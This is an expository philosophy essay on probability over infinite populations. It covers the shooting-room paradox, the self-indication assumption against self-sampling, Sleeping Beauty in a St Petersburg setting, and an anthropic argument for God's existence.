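Ratios of weights avoid the failure, and so do conditional probabilities taken as basic, as in Popper functions. With basic conditional probabilities, we have to choose the values directly, often guided by a limit. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, imagine a dart that is equally likely to hit any point of a square. A horizontal line across the middle has no area, so the dart has probability zero of landing on it. If we widen the line to a strip, half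 of the strip lies in the left half of the square, however thin the strip is. It is therefore natural to assign probability 1/2 to the dart being on the left, given that it lands on the line.

Evidence with probability zero can also bear on facts about the world. Suppose the builders of the corridor tossed a fair coin. On heads they painted rooms 1 to 10 red, on tails they painted rooms 1 to 1,000 red, and they painted all the others blue. You find that your room is red, which has probability zero in de Finetti's theory whether the coin landed heads or tails. If the corridor had only N rooms, with N at least 1,000, the probability of a red room would be 10/N on heads and 1,000/N on tails. After you saw red, the probability of tails would be 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent. N cancels, so this probability stays the same in the limit as N grows. Giving every room in the infinite corridor equal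 weight produces the same result. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, your probability for tails stays at about 50 per cent, because you would have expected a red room whichever way the coin landed.

Limits don't always settle the matter. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that choosing conditional probabilities for events of probability zero raises puzzles much like those of dividing a world's probability among its people. Dorr's *The Eternal Coin* combines the two problems. A fair coin is tossed every day, through an infinite past and an infinite future. Suppose it has landed heads on every day before today, an event of probability zero. The tosses are independent, which suggests that the probability of heads today is 1/2. But in any history with a first tails, the days with only heads before them are the day of that tails and every earlier day, and the coin lands heads on all of them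 except the last. If you don't know which of these infinitely many days today is and treat them alike, the probability of heads today is 1.

### The shooting room

The philosopher John Leslie devised a puzzle in which equal probabilities over an infinite population seem to change a person's chance of dying. In Bartha and Hitchcock's version, the population is countably infinite and everyone has a secret draft number. An executioner calls person 1 into a room and rolls two dice. If they come up double six, which has a chance of 1/36, everyone in the room dies and the game ends. Otherwise they go free, and the executioner calls the next nine people and rolls again, then the next ninety, and so on, with each new group making the total number called ten times as large.

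George is called and dies only if the dice show a double six, so he gives his death a probability of 1/36. His mother, Tracy, knows that he was called and then hears that the game has ended. The last group contains nine tenths of those called, or all of them if the game ends in the first round, so she gives his death a probability of 0.9. Yet the game had probability 1 of ending, and learning that an event with probability 1 has happened should not change any probabilities.

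If the probabilities of George's draft number are countably additive, the answer is 1/36 for both of them. Let qₙ be the probability that his number falls in the nth group. The executioner calls that group only if the first n − 1 rolls all miss, so George is called in round n with probability qₙ(35/36)ⁿ⁻¹. The probability that he is called and dies in round n is 1/36 of that. This ratio is the same in every round, so it also holds for the totals, and learning that the game has ended makes no difference.

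On this analysis, Tracy wrongly assumes that George is equally likely to be any of the people called. Suppose instead that George is person n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and that the game ends in the third round. Ninety of the hundred people called have died, but the probability that George is one of them is only about one in a thousand.

Bartha and Hitchcock find it disquieting that everyone must think they probably have a low number. To see what happens if all numbers are equally likely, they first consider a game with a limit of M rounds and a large finite population. If no double six comes up by round M, everyone still in the room goes free. The expected number of people called is

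- x^M/10 in games that reach the limit safely,
- (x^M − 1)/314 in games that end with a double six,

where x = 10 × 35/36, or about 9.7. Each further round is ten times as large and almost as likely to happen as the one before, so the longest games account for most of the people called. As M grows, the probability that the game is safe, given that George is called, tends to 314/324, or about 97 per cent. With a limit of 200 rounds, a safe game has a chance of only about 0.4 per cent before anyone learns whether George is called.

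George and Tracy are then both right. Given that George is called, the probability that the game ends with a double six is 5/162. If it does, he dies with probability 0.9, so his probability of dying, given that he is called, is 0.9 × 5/162 = 1/36.

| Given that George is called | Countably additive draft | All numbers equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a double six ends the game | 1 | 5/162 |
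| Probability that George dies | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Probability that he dies, once Tracy hears that the game has ended | 1/36 | 0.9 |

The original game has no limit on the number of rounds. If all numbers are equally likely, George has probability zero of being called, because the game almost certainly ends after calling finitely many people. Bartha and Hitchcock therefore have to define what it means to condition on the call. They give the game an infinite hyperreal number of rounds, calculate the ratios as in the finite case, and round the results to real numbers. They prove that the answer is the same for every sufficiently small infinite limit, and that it matches the right-hand column. The resulting probabilities are real-valued but only finitely additive. Conditioning on George's call lowers the probability that the game ends from 1 to about 3 per cent, so the news that it has ended is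 informative after all.

This reconciles the two calculations, but George must now be 97 per cent confident that fair dice will never show a double six, however often the executioner rolls them. He also knows that if he learned which round he was in, he would be certain again that the game would end, whichever round it was. So conglomerability fails here as well.

Weatherson describes a variant that is harder to resolve. Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands 6. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him as he was at the start, and rolls again for both of them, and so on, doubling the group each time. If a 6 never comes up, Dr Evil brings everyone back and tortures them all. Someone who supposes they have any particular serial number gives torture a probability of 1/6. If they instead suppose that the total number of people is 1, 3, 7 or any other possible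 number, indifference gives torture a probability above 1/2, because the last group is always more than half of the total. In the shooting room, the overall probability can be as low as 1/36 because an endless game spares everyone. Dr Evil tortures everyone if his game never ends, so no overall probability fits both calculations.

In this case the die rolls alone give an infinite population probability zero, and the second calculation applies indifference only to finite groups, so Finite Center Indifference doesn't avoid the problem. If all the people in each finite game are equally likely, and each person assigns the die its known chances, the probability of a game must be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of people in it. These products grow by a factor approaching 5/3 with each round, so their sum is infinite and they can't be scaled to sum to 1. Anyone who keeps countable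 additivity must therefore favour some of the people in a finite game over others, or assign the die something other than its known chances.

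## Comparing hypotheses with finite and infinite populations

To treat everyone in Weatherson's dice game alike while respecting the die's chances, we had to weight each possible game by its chance multiplied by the number of people in it. The same weighting works for hypotheses of any kind, including rival theories about the size of the universe. Under the general rule, called the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence supports each hypothesis in proportion to the number of people you might be, for all you know, if it is true.

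### One person or ten

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads and ten on tails. You are one of the people created and know nothing else. According to SIA, tails is ten times as likely as heads, so its probability is 10/11. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, state the rule as a procedure:

1. Give every center the prior probability of its world.
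2. Change this to zero for every center that your evidence rules out.
3. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The eleven centers, one on heads and ten on tails, each start with weight 1/2. Dividing by the total of 5.5 gives the center on heads probability 1/11. Evidence about which person you are can undo this shift toward tails. Suppose the ten people on tails wear badges numbered 1 to 10, the person on heads wears badge 1, and you find a 1 on your badge. Only one center on each side now fits your evidence, so the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

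One way to make sense of the rule is to allow a prior probability of being nobody. No world in the example has more than ten people, so each person gets a tenth of their world's probability. The probability that the coin lands heads and you are the one person is 1/20, and the probability that it lands heads and you are nobody is 9/20. The probability that it lands tails and you are any particular one of the ten people is also 1/20. When you learn that you are somebody, you rule out being nobody, which leaves eleven equally likely possibilities.

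In *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*, Adelstein defends SIA without mentioning the possibility of being nobody. The defence rests on the principle that the relative probability of two centers doesn't depend on which other centers exist. For example, whether Fred exists makes no difference to how likely you are to be Bob rather than James. Suppose one person is created if a fair coin lands heads, and ten if it lands tails. To compare the person on heads with the third person on tails, we ignore the other nine. Each of the two would then exist on one side of a fair coin, so you are equally likely to be either. The same holds for each of the ten people on tails, so tails is ten times as likely as heads, which is SIA's answer.

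The best-known rival, Self-Sampling, divides each world's probability among the people in it. The person on heads gets 1/2 and each person on tails gets 1/20, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 when you learn that you exist. Seeing badge 1 then raises it to 10/11. Under SIA, a theory with a trillion independent universes gains a factor of a trillion over a theory with one, which is also strange. Isaacs and colleagues are unhappy with this but don't think it decisive.

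### The hundred-sided die

In 2026 Adelstein extended the argument to an infinite population. Someone rolls a 100-sided die and creates one person if it lands on 1 to 99, and infinitely many people if it lands on 100. The first outcome is 99 times as likely as the second, so if we compare the lone person with any single member of the infinite population, that member has 1/99 of the lone person's weight. Because the population is infinite, Adelstein concludes that the probability that the die landed on 1 to 99 falls to zero.

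We can give the lone person weight 99 and each of the others weight 1. If a roll of 100 created a million people, the lone person's probability would be 99/1,000,099, or about 0.01 per cent. With infinitely many people, the total weight is infinite, as with an improper prior, so we cannot divide by it to turn the weights into probabilities.

Countable additivity doesn't yield Adelstein's conclusion either. Let p be the probability of being any given member of the infinite population, so that the lone person has probability 99p. As with the rooms of the corridor, no value of p works, so the infinite hypothesis gains no support.

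To show that the infinite population has probability 1, we need only finite additivity and a further rule, that the probabilities of all the hypotheses total 1 even though the probabilities of the individual centers do not. For any whole number N, the lone person and the first N members of the infinite population together have probability 99p + Np, which can't exceed 1. So the lone person's probability, 99p, is at most 99/(99 + N). Since N can be as large as we like, 99p is zero, and the further rule then gives the infinite population probability 1. The answer is the same however we number the infinite population.

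One can instead keep countable additivity and reject the equal weights. If the members of the infinite population have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the weights sum to 2 and the lone person's probability is 99/101, or about 98 per cent. But person 1 is then twice as likely as person 2 in the same world, and Adelstein's principle does not justify this difference.

Once the lone person's probability is zero, almost no evidence can raise it. Suppose the organisers send everyone a letter saying whether they are alone, each letter has a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and yours says that you are alone. In the infinite world, infinitely many people have received the same letter by mistake. Dividing their weight by a billion leaves it infinite, so you should still be certain that you are not alone.

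Learning your number does help, but it changes the probabilities abruptly. Suppose a woman in this experiment learns that she is person 1. Only two centers fit, with weights 99 and 1, so the probability that she is the only person jumps from 0 to 99 per cent. This is not a contradiction, since with a million people on a roll of 100 the probability would rise in the same way from 0.01 to 99 per cent. In that case, being person 1 was unlikely but possible to condition on, so ordinary conditioning explains the rise. In the infinite case it had probability zero, so she has to work from the weights.

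If the experiment were repeated many times, about 99 runs in 100 would contain one person, who would be certain, wrongly, that the population was infinite. Defenders of SIA can answer that in the remaining runs infinitely many people are certain of this and right. Adelstein adds that a real person should not be certain that the population is infinite, because SIA might be mistaken. Someone who gave SIA 90 per cent and Self-Sampling 10 per cent, and averaged their answers, would assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the one-person hypothesis.

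### Whether everyone shares the problem

Adelstein answers the objection that no uniform probability exists on an infinite set by saying that SIA violates this constraint "no more than anyone else" does. You can give each member of an infinite population probability zero, an infinitesimal probability, or no probability at all, and still give probability 1 to being one of them.

The zero option is coherent if we give up countable additivity, but it then has the problems shown by Dubins's example. Infinitesimal probabilities work better. If the infinite population has α members, the lone person has probability 99/(99 + α) and each of the others has probability 1/(99 + α). The woman's probability of being alone starts out infinitesimal, and ordinary conditioning raises it to 99 per cent. But if we allow for mistaken letters, it stays infinitesimal, because α divided by a billion is infinite.

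The last option does not work, because the lone person is also a particular person, whose probability is supposed to be 99 times that of each member of the infinite population. If those members have no probabilities, the lone person has none either, and we can't say that the probability of a roll of 1 to 99 is zero. If the lone person has probability zero, so does each member of the infinite population.

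The claim that everyone has the same problem is partly right, because anyone who thinks an infinite population is possible and wants to treat its members alike must decide how to spread probability over them. But in the die example, the infinite population keeps its prior probability of 1 per cent under Self-Sampling, so the problem affects only 1 per cent of your probability, whereas under SIA it affects all of it.

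The physicist Aron Wall raised a similar objection with Adelstein, who reports the exchange in *Breaking The Fourth Wall*. Wall said that a theory that gives paradoxical results when X = 3 has a more serious problem if it also implies that X = 3. Adelstein replies that if an infinite population is even possible, there has to be some way to reason about it, and that ethics and decision theory also break down in infinite cases. A reader of the post saw no reason to expect a general method now, since mathematicians have spent a century finding out which situations probability theory can't handle.

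### Infinite weight from finite worlds

SIA can fail even if everyone is certain that the population is finite. Suppose the prior probability that there are exactly n people is proportional to 1/n². This ordinary distribution gives 61 per cent to one person, 15 per cent to two and 7 per cent to three. SIA multiplies the weight for n people by n, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these weights is infinite, so no rescaling makes them add up to 1.

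If the population is capped at a million, SIA gives about 7 per cent probability to there being only one person, and about half to populations above a thousand. If the cap is a trillion, one person gets 3.5 per cent, and populations above a million get about half. Without a cap, every population size gets probability zero. You would then be certain that the population is finite, but also certain that it is larger than any number you pick.

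To avoid this, the prior expected number of people must be finite. A prior proportional to 1/n³ meets this condition, because multiplying by n gives weights of 1/n², which have a finite sum. In the version of SIA with a probability of being nobody, each center's share is 1 divided by the largest number of centers in any world, which does not exist if populations have no upper limit. Isaacs and colleagues therefore note that this version covers infinitely many worlds only if the number of centers per world is bounded. Self-Sampling does not have this problem, because it requires only that each world be finite.

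Self-Sampling has a disadvantage when you learn your number. With the 1/n² prior, someone who learns that they are person 1 must raise the probability that nobody else exists from 61 to 83 per cent. SIA leaves it at 61 per cent, because each world contains one person 1 and the weights return to the prior. SIA's weights also have a finite total for someone who learns that they are person 10. The probability of more than a thousand people is then about 1 per cent, although it was 100 per cent before they learned their number.

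The failure also weakens a broader claim of Adelstein's, that if two physical theories start out equally probable, and one implies infinitely many people while the other implies finitely many, the first takes all the probability. This follows if the finite theory has a finite expected population. But suppose it says only that the population is n with probability proportional to 1/n². Its total weight is then infinite too, and the comparison depends on how we take the limit:

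- If we count the people numbered up to K in every world and let K grow, the infinite theory's weight grows like K and the finite theory's only like the logarithm of K. The infinite theory ends up with probability 1.
- If we take the finite worlds in order of size, and add one member of the infinite population each time the size grows tenfold, the finite theory gains weight 1.4 for every 1 that the infinite theory gains. It ends up with about 58 per cent.

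Both procedures eventually include every center. The first looks more natural, but this advantage depends on a numbering of people that the theories may not include.

### Sleeping Beauty in St Petersburg

The same divergence arises in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, where the centers are one person's awakenings. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan but cannot tell the awakenings apart. "Thirders" think she should assign heads probability 1/3 when she wakes, as SIA implies, and "halfers" think she should assign it 1/2. The dispute has lasted more than two decades. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, gives another argument for 1/3, in which Beauty has a lucid dream on each day.

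In 2010 Jacob Ross argued that the usual reasoning for 1/3 commits thirders to a wider rule, the Generalized Thirder Principle. Under this principle, when Beauty first wakes, her probability for each hypothesis must be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of times she wakes if it is true. Ross then modelled a case on the St Petersburg game, in which a prize of 2ⁿ dollars has probability 1/2ⁿ for every positive integer n (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*). In Ross's version, the researchers wake Beauty 2ⁿ times with probability 1/2ⁿ. Every product is 1, so Beauty must give equal probabilities to infinitely many hypotheses, which countable additivity forbids.

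Ross arranged the case so that no hypothesis involves infinitely many awakenings. The principle of indifference used in the case, like Builes's fallback for the corridor, covers only finite groups. Ross nevertheless accepted both the Generalized Thirder Principle and countable additivity. He concluded that Beauty faces a rational dilemma, a situation in which no opinion is fully rational.

Weighting can also leave simple questions without an answer. *The Ultimate Sleeping Beauty Problem* asks how likely it is that the number of flips in such an experiment was even. Without weighting, the answer is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. But if Beauty wakes 3ⁿ times after n flips, and we multiply the probability of each n by its number of awakenings, the weights are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on. As we add more of them, the even numbers' share of the total approaches 60 per cent when we stop at an even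 n and 40 per cent when we stop at an odd one, so it has no limit. The post doesn't treat this as strong evidence against 1/3, and compares it to the problem that the St Petersburg game poses for expected utility.

One way out is to find an argument for 1/3 that does not generalise. Weatherson (2013), in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty*, proposes two rules for this purpose:

- First Day: given that this is her first awakening, Beauty's probability for each hypothesis equals its chance.
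- Last Day: given that this is her last awakening, the same holds.

In the argument for First Day, the researchers toss the coin on Monday night. If today is Monday, the toss hasn't happened yet, and Beauty has no evidence about how it will land. The argument for Last Day starts after the experiment, when her probability for heads should be 1/2 again. She then knows that her last awakening was on Monday if the coin landed heads and on Tuesday if it landed tails. She has learned nothing else since that awakening, so her probability for heads at that time, given the same claim, should already have been 1/2.

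First Day implies that "Monday and heads" is as likely as "Monday and tails", and Last Day implies that it is as likely as "Tuesday and tails", so all three have probability 1/3. The argument does not directly compare the two awakenings on tails.

Weatherson's rules differ from Ross's Generalized Thirder Principle if, for example, Beauty wakes once on heads and three times on tails. Ross's principle gives heads 1/4. Weatherson's rules also allow 1/5 for heads, with 1/5 for Monday, 2/5 for Tuesday and 1/5 for Wednesday on tails, because they constrain only the first and last awakenings. Ross pointed out in 2012 that an earlier argument of Weatherson's for First Day, in which a time traveller shows Beauty a film of herself waking, did lead to the general principle. Weatherson accepted this and traced the result to an equivocation between Beauty's opinions before and after she sees the film.

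In Ross's St Petersburg case, this approach leaves room for countably additive probabilities. The last awakening under each hypothesis can have a weight equal to the hypothesis's chance, and the earlier ones can split an equal weight among themselves. The weights then have a finite total, and each hypothesis keeps its original chance. But if Beauty wakes 1,024 times, the last awakening gets half of that hypothesis's probability, although she can't observe any difference between it and the other 1,023. Weatherson, who already rejected indifference, can accept this, but someone drawn to SIA because it treats indistinguishable people alike cannot.

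The preprint *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* instead attributes the problem to the infinite expected number of awakenings. Suppose Beauty dislikes every awakening. Two teams have each drawn a number of awakenings for her from the St Petersburg distribution, and she has been assigned to the first team.

1. A judge who knows neither number offers to halve her sentence if she moves to the second team. The teams are alike, so she accepts.
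2. The first team reveals its number, say 16. The judge offers to send her back for twice that, 32 awakenings.
3. If she stays, her expected number of awakenings is infinite, so she accepts.

She now faces 32 awakenings when she could have had 16, and the same happens whatever number the first team reveals. Halfers face the same problem, since they keep the original chances, which make the expected number of awakenings infinite. The preprint concludes that the thirder principle does not create the difficulty. The argument assumes that there is no limit to how much Beauty minds additional awakenings. Even if it succeeds, SIA has a difficulty of its own when expectations are infinite, because Beauty's probabilities fail as well as her decisions.

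The preprint also argues against avoiding the problem by giving up countable additivity. Suppose someone gives every whole number probability zero in a random draw. Five such draws are made, and 120 people each see the results in a different order. Before each result, a person may pay $1 for a bet that returns $2 if the next number is larger than all the ones they have seen. Everyone is certain of winning every bet. The bet on the largest number wins in every order, but the bet on the second largest wins only when it comes before the largest, which happens in half the orders. The bet on the third largest wins in a third of them, and so on. At most 274 of the 600 bets win, so the group pays $600 and gets back no more than $548. People who share the same opinions and pool their money are therefore sure to lose as a group, although no individual is sure to lose.

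### Larger infinities and the argument for theism

SIA gives little guidance on comparing two infinite populations of the same size. In Adelstein's hotel, a coin toss puts either one person or a billion people at each room number. The outcome with a billion per room number seems a billion times more likely if we match the populations room by room, but the two outcomes seem equally likely if we match them person by person. Under Adelstein's principle, any person in one population is as likely to be you as any person in the other, and this is true on both pairings.

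Infinite populations can also differ in size, just as an interval has more points than there are whole numbers. Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members, so there are more sets of points than points, and no infinite size is the largest. In *Breaking The Fourth Wall*, Adelstein holds that SIA implies we should believe in as many people as there could be, whether that is the number of sets of points, a larger size, or too many to form a set.

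The die argument does not extend to this conclusion. In that argument, the lone person's probability had to be a fixed multiple of each other person's, and finite additivity forced it to zero. Suppose instead that heads creates one person for each whole number and tails creates one for each point of an interval. We can give every individual probability zero while still giving heads and tails 1/2 each, and all the comparisons between individuals hold. So finite additivity doesn't favour the larger population. Counting people doesn't favour it either, since the total is infinite in both cases.

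A stronger rule does favour the uncountable population. If we put everyone from both outcomes in a single pool, we can apply the rule that gives countable groups probability 0 and their complements probability 1. Tails then has probability 1 and countable additivity holds, which is harder to achieve in the step from one person to infinitely many. But the rule ignores the coin's chances, so Tails would still have probability 1 if its chance were one in a googol.

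For every infinite size there is a larger one, so the comparison does not end with any particular infinite population. Suppose a sequence of hypotheses with ever larger infinite populations has prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a larger infinity always overwhelms a smaller one, each hypothesis is overwhelmed by the next, and every one of them gets probability zero. Adelstein avoids this by supposing that there is a greatest possible population. But if that population is too large to form a set, it has no size in standard set theory, and ordinary measure theory does not assign it a probability.

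Adelstein builds an argument for the existence of God on these comparisons. *We Finally Published the Paper on the Anthropic Argument For God's Existence* sets it out in four steps:

1. SIA is correct.
2. If so, the number of people is a very large infinity.
3. Such a number is far more probable if God exists than if not.
4. So the number of people is strong evidence for theism.

The published paper does not defend the first step and argues only about what follows from it. The third step rests on the idea that creating people is good, so a God would probably create a great many, whereas a universe without God would need something contrived to contain uncountably many people. An atheist could posit uncountably many universes, but would then have to explain why that is more or less plausible than positing God.

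Wall objects that the argument causes a problem for induction even if it succeeds. If there are as many people for whom the future will resemble the past as people for whom it won't, SIA seems to give you no definite probability of being in the first group. Adelstein answers that a loving God would not want people to be generally deceived, so a theist can trust induction. This answer also uses theism to justify induction, and it relies on a judgement about God's purposes that doesn't come from SIA.

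A more direct objection is to the second step. When a calculation in physics gives an infinite answer, physicists usually conclude that the theory has failed in that range, as they did when classical physics implied that a hot oven contains infinite energy. On this view, SIA diverges when we apply it to all possible populations, so the calculation supports no conclusion about how many people there are.

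This seems too strong for the die example. The lone person's share falls to zero in every order of counting, and someone willing to give up countable additivity can accept that result. It is much more persuasive against the second step of the argument for theism. The comparison in that step needs an additional rule about sizes of infinity, and under that rule the answer keeps moving to a larger population unless we assume there is a largest one.
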